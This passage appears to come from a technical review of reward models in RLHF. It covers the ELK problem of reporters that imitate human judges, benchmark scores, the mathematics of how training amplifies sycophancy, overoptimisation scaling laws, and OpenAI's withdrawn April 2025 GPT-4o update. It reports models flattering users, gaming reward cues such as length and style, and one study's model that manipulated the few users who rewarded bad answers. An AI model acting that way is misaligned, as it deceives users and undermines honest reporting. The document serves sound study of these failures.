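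#### What favours the judge-predictor

Mistaken labels favour the judge-predictor over the truth-based rule. In the thousand comparisons, both rules fit the 895 correct labels, but only the judge-predictor fits the 105 wrong ones. On the 100 uncheckable pairs, a truth-based score can do no better than give both answers equal marks, with a fitting penalty of 0.69 per pair, because favouring the correct answer would raise the penalty more often than it lowered it. A score that follows the judges' shared cue can bring the penalty close to zero. Training therefore pushes a truth-based score towards equal marks on these pairs and further favours learning the cue.

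Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this effect but mostly set it aside to ask whether even flawless labels would be enough. They conclude that such labels alone would not guarantee a model that reports the truth. They then look for a training method that would, with one side proposing methods and the other trying to describe situations where they fail.

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. If the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits number 9, an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it. The operator still labels the result correctly, so a reporter that copies the observer loses points. But the reporter could instead predict what a more careful person would conclude after checking all hundred flaws. That rule also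 fits the new labels, and it fails only when an attack relies on something no person understands. Better judges reduce the number of cases where imitation goes wrong, but a model that imitates them is still not tracking the truth.

#### What might favour the truth-reporter

Other proposals change the training so that it prefers one rule when both fit the labels equally well. One such change is to penalise complexity, which should favour the truth-reporter only as long as it is the simpler rule. The truth-reporter needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, whereas the judge-predictor needs a working model of human belief. The dictionary grows as the predictor gets larger and its concepts less familiar, while the model of human belief stays the same size, so past some point the judge-predictor is simpler.

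Christiano and colleagues find penalising computation more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the truth-reporter can look up the answer, while the judge-predictor must work out what a person would conclude from the video. The penalty therefore favours the truth-reporter when the human reasoning is laborious. This advantage may disappear if the training questions need only easy human reasoning, and the researchers leave open whether choosing the questions carefully could preserve it.

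A third idea is to compare answers across situations, such as two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. A judge-predictor will report tampering only in the obvious one, and this inconsistency might expose it. However, it could avoid detection by also predicting which inconsistencies people would notice. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related suggestion to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Its counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that would fit the video.

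All these counterexamples come from a deliberately severe standard, under which a single conceivable failure defeats a method, however unlikely that failure is in practice. They show that a model can fit the labels without tracking truth, but they are poor evidence about what ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. Christiano put the chance that some method could meet even the severe standard at perhaps 50%.

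A sharper objection, from the LessWrong discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, is that training does not simply select whichever behaviour earns the most reward. Each reward strengthens whatever computation produced the behaviour, so a model may never develop the computation that would exploit a flaw in the grading. It is fair to object that a model won't necessarily imitate just because the labels reward imitation. But the objection has less force for a reward model than for a chatbot, because the fitting procedure compares the reward model with the judges' labels on every pair and corrects it whenever it departs from them. The reward model is therefore unlikely to miss a systematic habit that shows up in thousands of labels.

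Real reward models seem to learn a mix of truth and human preference, since the Claude 2 reward model chose more truthful replies when the user had asked for strict accuracy.

### Checks by experts

Developers do not have to test a reward model against ordinary judges. Experts can audit the labels, which is the best reply to the fourth premise. An audit works if the experts have a better check than the judges do and can apply it to the pairs that matter.

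The pairs that matter are also the ones experts most often fail to settle. The fact-checking annotators in the previous section, for example, left 29% of claims undecided. Suppose auditors review the thousand comparisons and settle all 900 checkable pairs but only 30 of the other 100, and find that the judges were right on 12 of those 30. If the auditors drop the 70 unsettled pairs, the judges appear to be right on 867 of 930, or 93.2%, when the true figure is 89.5%. An audit can therefore remove many errors and still overstate the quality of the labels, unless it reports the unsettled cases separately.

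Developers also test reward models indirectly, by training a language model against the reward and asking people to rate its outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this procedure uses human approval for both training and evaluation, so failures in one tend to coincide with failures in the other. The procedure is also expensive, and its result depends on many choices about how to train the language model.

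### What the benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can avoid this circularity when their labels come from something other than preference. The main benchmarks differ a good deal in where their labels come from.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. PPE Preference scores a reward model by how often it predicts users' votes on Chatbot Arena. PPE Correctness uses responses to exam questions, math problems, programming tasks and precise formatting instructions, and identifies the correct ones using a known answer or an automatic check. JudgeBench likewise pairs a correct response with an incorrect one on difficult knowledge, reasoning, math and coding questions.

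RM-Bench pairs sound and faulty answers on chat, mathematics, code and safety, and varies the style of each. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones. RewardBench 2 covers factuality, mathematics, instruction-following, safety and staying on the subject, and most of its items require picking the one good answer out of four. Zhang and colleagues count its factuality and mathematics items as tests of correctness, and those on instruction-following and staying on the subject as tests of preference.

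Wang and colleagues published scores for all of these in September 2026, though many of the models they compared are older. The table gives a selection, in per cent.

| Model | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o as an AI judge | 67.7 | 67.1 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
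| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an AI judge | 67.3 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 64.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| DRM-Multi-8B | 62.5 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 65.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 52.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 76.7 |

Models that predict votes well also tend to identify correct answers well, as one would expect if voters are usually right. But the two PPE scores have different ceilings. No model can approach 100% on PPE Preference, because voters disagree with each other, while a model that always identified the correct answer would score 100% on PPE Correctness. The Skywork model's 70.6% on PPE Preference may therefore be closer to the best possible score than its 75.1% on PPE Correctness.

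A reward model's score on one benchmark can also poorly predict its score on another. QRM-Gemma matches the Nemotron model on RewardBench 2, at 76.7%, but does barely better than guessing on either half of PPE.

The best results of 2026 are much higher. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 84.1% on RewardBench 2, 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench for a version of the Skywork model that is the same size but built on Llama 3.1. The paper's own system, an AI judge that follows written evaluation procedures, scores 85.0%, 91.5% and 82.1% on the same tests. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores 93.8% on RM-Bench but 76.4% on PPE overall.

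#### Gains in preference that cost correctness

Zhang and colleagues also showed that training can move the two kinds of score in opposite directions. They taught AI judges to write out their reasoning in one of two styles. A broad judge weighs many qualities of each answer, such as clarity, tone and accuracy. A deep judge first solves the problem itself and then examines a few points closely. For comparison, they trained a third judge on ordinary, unstructured reasoning.

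After the first stage of training, the broad judge scored 1.1 points higher than the ordinary one on preference tasks and 2.0 points lower on correctness tasks. The deep judge gained 0.6 points on correctness and lost 2.3 on preference. After all three were trained further with reinforcement learning on the same data, the broad judge was 2.1 points ahead of the ordinary judge on preference and 4.9 points behind on correctness. A developer who measured only preference would have called the broad style an improvement.

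A judge trained on both styles, broad for preference and deep for correctness, beat all the others on both measures, so the conflict wasn't inevitable. Finding this out required separate scores for preference and correctness, because in a single average the broad judge's gain on one would have partly cancelled its loss on the other.

#### Averages that hide the hard cases

A reward model can have a respectable overall score and still do worse than guessing on part of the test. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a widely used set of preference data. The model averaged 66.9% on RM-Bench, with 87.6% on the easy comparisons and 70.6% on the normal ones. On the hard comparisons, where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, it scored 42.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

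Newer and larger models have reduced this weakness. The smallest second-generation Skywork model listed in *Patterning in Practice* has 0.6 billion parameters and scores 90.3% on easy comparisons and 54.8% on hard ones. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 91.9% and 70.1%. The easy score rises by less than 2 points and the hard score by more than 15, so a test with only easy comparisons would have shown little of the progress.

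The original RewardBench, which RewardBench 2 replaced, comes close to being such a test. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for the reward model SteerLM-RM-70B of 88.8% on the original RewardBench and 52.5% on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for gaps like this. When training rewards only the right verdict, a model can reach it by relying on length and formatting, which often predict the label. An AI judge may even write a plausible list of criteria to justify a verdict reached this way. The verdict still counts as a success, and the fault shows only when style and substance favor different answers.

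PPE Correctness includes some questions that experts have settled but ordinary people find hard to judge. Its GPQA questions, written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, are difficult for educated people outside the field even with a search engine. Zhang and colleagues list results for fourteen AI judges, each with between 7 and 16 billion parameters. These judges pick the correct answer 64% to 89% of the time on the mathematics problems, but only 51% to 56% of the time on GPQA, where guessing would give 50%. So they do little better than chance where answers are hard to check, but these results can't show why. Models of that size may lack the scientific knowledge, which would produce the same scores as a habit copied from human judges.

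Even a correctness benchmark can include only questions with settled answers, so it leaves out those that experts can't resolve or that nobody has paid them to resolve. Most requests for advice about a particular person's headache, lease or business plan fall into these groups.

#### From benchmark answers to the answers of new models

A score also describes a reward model's behaviour on the benchmark's answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward, and stresses that accuracy depends on the pairs chosen. During training, the reward model scores answers written by the language model being trained. If those answers differ substantially from the benchmark's, the accuracy measured on the benchmark can mislead.

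*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence of such a gap. It ranks 18 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, once by correctness on standard benchmarks and once by the scores a reward model gave their answers to requests from Chatbot Arena users. That reward model had learned from more than five million human comparisons, and its developers validated it against human preferences held out from training, which is the kind of test described in the fourth premise. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings correlated at 0.77 for coding, 0.57 for mathematics and 0.70 for a mixture of specialist subjects.

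With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B instead, the strongest model in the table above, the correlations fell to 0.26, 0.46 and 0.22. So a reward model that picks the correct answer three times out of four on PPE Correctness ranked current language models in an order only loosely related to their correctness. This comparison is imperfect because the reward model's ranking and the correctness ranking rest on different questions, and a model can be better at open-ended requests than at examinations. Models close in ability can also change places easily. But the two reward models scored the same answers, and their rankings correlated at only 0.42, 0.62 and 0.35, so they can't both be reliable guides to quality, however quality is defined.

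### Why a small average error can allow a bad result

The harm from a reward model's errors is proportional to their number until a developer uses the scores to train a language model. This changes because training reinforces outputs that score highly, and some of the highest scores may be errors.

Suppose a request has 1,000 possible answers, all equally common in the test data. Each has a true value between 0 and 1, and the best answer is worth 1. The reward model scores 999 of them exactly right but gives 1.5 to the other, a false answer worth 0.

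This reward model is very accurate by the usual measures. Its average error is 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.0015. The 1,000 answers form 499,500 possible pairs, and only 999 of them include the false answer, so the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a language model trained to get the highest score, without any constraint, will give the false answer every time. The language model's regret, meaning the true value of the best available answer minus the true value of the answer it gives, is then 1, the largest possible.

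The arithmetic works because two different distributions are involved. Average error weights each answer by how often it appears in the test data. The damage depends on how often the trained model gives the answer. In general,

error that the trained model meets ≤ average test error × the largest ratio between an answer's frequency after training and its frequency in the test data

In the example, training raises the false answer's frequency from 1 in 1,000 to every time, so the ratio is 1,000 and the error grows from 0.0015 to 1.5. Low test error would guarantee a good result only if the error were still small after being multiplied by that ratio, which can be enormous when any paragraph of English is a possible answer. A KL penalty keeps the ratio down by penalizing large departures from the base model, but a big enough error in the score can still outweigh the penalty.

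The example shows that test accuracy can't rule out such an error. It doesn't show that the error must exist or that training will find it. Judges' mistakes are a reason to worry about it, because a cue that fools people on questions they can't check can raise the scores of many false answers at once, and none of those answers will count as errors on a test labelled by judges.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained against it, and finds that reward models of similar accuracy can give quite different results. How accuracy is measured also affects how well it predicts performance. Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained the same language model against three reward models. The trained models ranked in the same order on two chat benchmarks as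 the reward models did on average test score. But three reward models is a small sample, and AI judges score both benchmarks on overall quality, so the match concerns preference more than truth.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described, in two public accounts, a version of GPT-4o that passed most of its tests but that the company later had to withdraw. GPT-4o was at the time the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each combined many small changes that staff had tested separately.

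The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The company considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

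Before release, the update generally scored well on offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of requests), including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured it.

Several of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend long periods talking to each new model before launch, reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of these unmeasured impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

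The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's accounts, appeared that week and attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

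The episode closely fits the argument's third and fourth premises. Users' approval was a reward in training, and their approval in the A/B test then helped justify the release. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would probably do well on a test of whether it pleased them. The experts' discomfort was the only evidence based on a different standard.

The episode is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, gave no results from training with and without the signal, and named several changes that may have contributed. The fault was also one that people could notice, since extravagant praise for a bad idea is visible in the reply itself. Most users would not notice that a fluent statement about a medicine was false, so they would not complain about it.

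OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for stopping a launch, and to act on testers' judgements even when A/B results look good.

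## How training against the reward enlarges a small bias

A small error in a reward model's scores does little harm until a developer uses those scores to train a language model. In the example of the 1,000 answers, the damage came from one wildly overrated answer, but slightly overrating many answers can do as much. If a reward model scores flattering answers a little too high, training makes them more common, and stronger training increases the effect.

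*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics for answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. The formulas aren't specific to agreement, so they also apply to a confident tone or any other feature that earns extra reward.

### How the reward reweights the base model's answers

So far β has been the weight on the KL penalty in the training objective. Shapira and colleagues put 1/β there instead, so that β stands for optimisation pressure, and a larger β lets the model move further. From here on β has their meaning:

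average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

Suppose training has found the best possible mix of answers to one prompt. Then moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. Adding probability to an answer gains its reward and costs (1/β) × log(trained probability / base probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Reward minus cost must therefore come out equal for all answers, because otherwise it would pay to move some probability. Solving for the trained probability gives

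trained probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training runs only approximate this ideal, but it shows what they are heading for.

Suppose a user makes a mistake, and 20% of the base model's answers agree with it while 80% correct it. Each agreeing answer receives one more unit of reward than each correction. The odds of agreement start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^β. At β = 1 the odds are 0.68, so about 40% of answers agree with the mistake. At β = 2 the odds are 1.85, and about 65% agree.

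A lead of one unit means that judges pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time, which is a fairly strong preference. Training with a higher β can amplify a weaker preference to the same level. If judges pick the agreeing answer only 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5^β. The trained model then gives the agreeing answer 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

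Best-of-N can enlarge the bias more. Suppose each sample has an 80% chance of being a correction, and every agreeing answer outscores every correction. The chosen answer then agrees unless all N samples are corrections, so the share of chosen answers that agree is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a lead of a hundredth of a unit has the same effect as a lead of ten. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so the shares would be lower.

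### When a behaviour grows and when it shrinks

The general result concerns covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the base model's own answers to the prompt, the behaviour tends to go with a high value of exp(β × reward). Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the mistake and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

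trained share − base share = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. When there are only two kinds of answer and p is the base share of agreement, the right-hand side becomes

p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers and M₀ the same average among corrections. In the example at β = 1, with corrections scoring 0, this is 0.16 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.34 = 0.205, the rise from 20% to about 40%.

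Under weak pressure, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the shift is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the difference in mean reward between the two groups, so the group with the higher mean reward grows. For best-of-N, the shift is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of base answers that score no higher than a given answer. Unlike the training formula, this one is exact for best-of-N as it is actually run.

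Because of the factor p(1 − p), the shift depends heavily on how close the base model's p was to 0 or 1. The table shows how often the trained model agrees when agreement earns one extra unit of reward.

| Base share | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

A base model that almost always corrects the mistake still does so after training, but one that wavers moves by 20 points or more. When β is small, the change is largest at a base share of 50%. As β grows, the normalizing constant Z shifts this peak lower, to about 27% at β = 2.

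Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from this amplification, but that seems right only under moderate training pressure. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor wherever they start, so agreement that appears in one answer in 1,000 becomes about seven times as common at β = 2 and would make up 96% of answers at β = 10. The base model may also be less confident on questions where its training text is thin or contradictory. Judges often can't check those questions either, although what is hard for models only loosely matches what is hard for people.

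#### A few very high scores

Strong pressure can also reverse the direction of the shift, because exp(β × reward) grows so fast that a few extreme scores dominate the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the other scores 5, perhaps because it is unusually fluent and cites impressive sources. Corrections score 0.95 higher on average, so the reward model looks sound. If 20% of the base model's answers agree, that share falls to 14% at β = 0.5, but is back up to 19% at β = 1 and reaches 88% at β = 2.

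The answers that cause this reversal make up 0.2% of the base model's output. With best-of-16, a developer would see agreement drop from 20% to 3% and might well be pleased. With best-of-1,000, agreement would rise to 86%. The opposite reversal can also happen. Shapira and colleagues work through a case in which agreeing answers score higher on average, but a few outstanding corrections win under strong optimization.

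Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined whether the KL penalty protects against extreme scores. They found that this depends on how quickly errors in the reward become rare as they get larger. If the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, loosening the penalty can produce arbitrarily large real improvements. If it is heavy-tailed, so that large errors become rare more slowly, a model can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

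This happens because KL divergence rises only slightly when a small share of the output changes. Moving 1% of the output onto answers that the base model writes once in a billion times adds a divergence of only about 0.15. If those answers score 1,000 units too high, the average reward goes up by 10, with the other 99% of the output unchanged. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is reassuring about the catastrophic case. But that finding doesn't rule out the reversal in the example above, where no score exceeds 5.

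### From the judges' picks to the reward gap

Optimisation enlarges a lead in the scores but does not create one, so the lead must already be in the reward model. Shapira and colleagues trace it back to the comparisons. Take one prompt and sort its possible answers into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that correct it. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, has no bearing on which group deserves the higher score. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can separate the groups. The bias statistic B is therefore an average over mixed pairs:

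B = average of log(chance that the judge picks the agreeing answer / chance that the judge picks the correction)

If judges pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is log(1.5), or 0.41. When the judges' picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and data is unlimited, B equals the difference in mean reward between the two groups. A positive B then means that training will make the model agree with the mistake more often, at least if the training is gentle.

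You can't tell the sign of B just by counting wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so clumsy that they win only 0.5% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all mixed pairs, yet B is −0.16, because in log-odds the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Gentle training would slightly reduce agreement here. Training at β = 1 would already be strong enough to increase it, from 20% to 25%, because the reweighting removes nearly all the clumsy answers and keeps the ones that win.

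Real picks never fit the formula exactly. In that case the reward gap is at least

B − (average misfit on mixed pairs) / (δ(1 − δ))

provided that every probability, the judges' and the reward model's, lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities range from 10% to 90% and the reward model misses them by 2 points on average, the correction is 0.02 / 0.09 = 0.22, and a B of 0.41 still guarantees a positive gap. With a larger misfit the guarantee lapses. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is positive and the fitted gap is negative.

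#### Do people judge their own prompts differently?

Judges might favour agreement because they like the more supportive reply, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when judges wrote the prompt themselves, since people who put a misconception into a question presumably believe it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that training on users' judgments of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent annotators' judgments.

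The closest thing to a comparison is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI grader to rate how agreeable each answer was in three human preference datasets. For each dataset, it took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in the public Anthropic dataset, where crowdworkers choose as if they had written the requests, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, had a margin of 8.6, so its voters don't stand out on this overall measure.

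They do stand out when the user has made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases the margin is 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The conjecture predicts this pattern, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and judges, so authorship may explain little of the difference.

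A preference for agreement is not always a bias. In the Anthropic and Arena data, preferred answers were also about 14 points more agreeable when the user had made a valid factual claim, where agreeing is correct. Amplifying the preference does no harm on those prompts. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out the risk that the model learns a general link between agreement and reward from data in which agreement was usually deserved.

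Experiments on conversations also give mixed results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, both for hypothetical situations and in live conversations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed topics with an AI were less satisfied with an objective persona (3.76) than with the ordinary assistant (4.41). But the ordinary assistant also scored higher than two deliberately sycophantic personas, so extra flattery did not make these users more satisfied.

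Averages over users can also hide a bias that training will enlarge. The reweighting works separately for each prompt, so if a few users reward bad answers and the model can tell them apart, everyone else's ordinary feedback doesn't dilute the effect on those few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) demonstrates this with simulated users in a therapy-like chat, only 2% of whom gave positive feedback when they shouldn't have. The trained model learned to recognise these users from what they had written earlier and behaved harmfully towards them, but normally with the rest.

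### What public reward models reward

The theory doesn't show how often real reward models favour agreement with a mistake. To find out, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's right one. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with a hidden instruction to put factual accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which had between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

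On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. It was about the same for all three reward models, whatever their size.

They then tested whether these gaps predict the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative and ran best-of-N on each group, using answers from a language model that had not been used to measure the gaps. As N grew, agreement with the mistake became more common in the positive-gap group and less common in the negative-gap group, as the covariance result predicts. This fits Sharma and colleagues' earlier observation that best-of-N can reduce some kinds of sycophancy. After reinforcement learning, the language model also agreed with mistakes more often than before.

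The best-of-N result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the 30–40% figure is for how often it occurs. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the instruction to support the user may also have made the answers warmer or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues did not control for this, so some of the gap may be a reward for style. Some prompts also contain no mistake to agree with. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

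Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrated this more recently, using an AI judge instead of a fitted reward model. They picked 20 attractive values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on the rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value, then counted how often each copy agreed with a claim that needed correcting.

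After 10 training steps, the two sets of models differed by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. The bias grew with training, as the formula predicts, but stayed small. The figure for the emphasised values was 39.9%, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. With 20 randomly chosen values, some differences were in the expected direction and others in the opposite one.

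It is harder to say whether the mechanism explains the sycophancy of deployed models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of 17 language models, which found that alignment tuning amplifies sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning strengthen resistance to it. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't isolate the reward's effect. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would cancel the shift, but they have not tried it in training.

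### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers had observed the general pattern, usually called overoptimisation, years before anyone derived it for sycophancy. The reward model's scores keep rising while the quality they are supposed to track levels off and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this pattern carefully.

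Asking people to rate answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a model instead. They chose the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

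The gold score first rose with KL divergence and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty, in their setting, did no more than stop training early, since it gave no better gold score for the same divergence.

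Random error in the proxy would not produce the downturn. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for noise, but the gold score still keeps rising. Gao and colleagues suspect that optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the patterns the proxy learned hold. For instance, a proxy may have learned to favour longer answers because they were better in its training data. Training then lengthens the answers past the point where length helps, because the proxy rewards this cue whether or not it still goes with quality.

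Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation and two similar methods. They measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that it again rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the largest models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

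#### Better judges that make worse teachers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests whether the more accurate of two reward models always trains the better language model, using AI judges of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

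On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold standard more often than judges that gave only a verdict, at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. In one case, a version of a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better story-writing model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

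The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The result depends on the gold standard too. When a different AI judge compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from models trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

### How much more data helps

More comparisons make a reward model harder to exploit, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable improvement in gold reward grows roughly as

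√(min(log M, K))

The formula comes from treating training as choosing the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, so it can't identify anything better than the best of those. A KL divergence of K allows about as much selection as taking the best of e^K samples. The tighter of these two limits determines the result. More optimisation would still bring real improvement when K is well below log M, but once K is well above it, further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors.

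To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and applied each to 8,192 answers per test prompt. A curve based on the square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, with both best-of-N and the exponential reweighting from the start of this section. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted about as well.

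Improvement grows slowly with more data, with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies M by 500 but the square root of log M by only 1.4. Doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3%. The sensible KL budget also grows slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons.

The law also held with noisy labels. In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues had the gold model choose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. This changed about a third of the labels, and the curve fitted nearly as well. But these errors were random and did not follow a cue. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

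### What a gold reward model cannot reveal

When a reward model is used as the ground truth, its scores are correct by definition, so the gap between the gold and proxy scores is purely imitation error. Judge error can't appear, because the gold model's scores aren't checked against anything else. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They note that a second kind of overoptimisation comes from the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, for example when judges choose answers that only appear to do what the judges intended.

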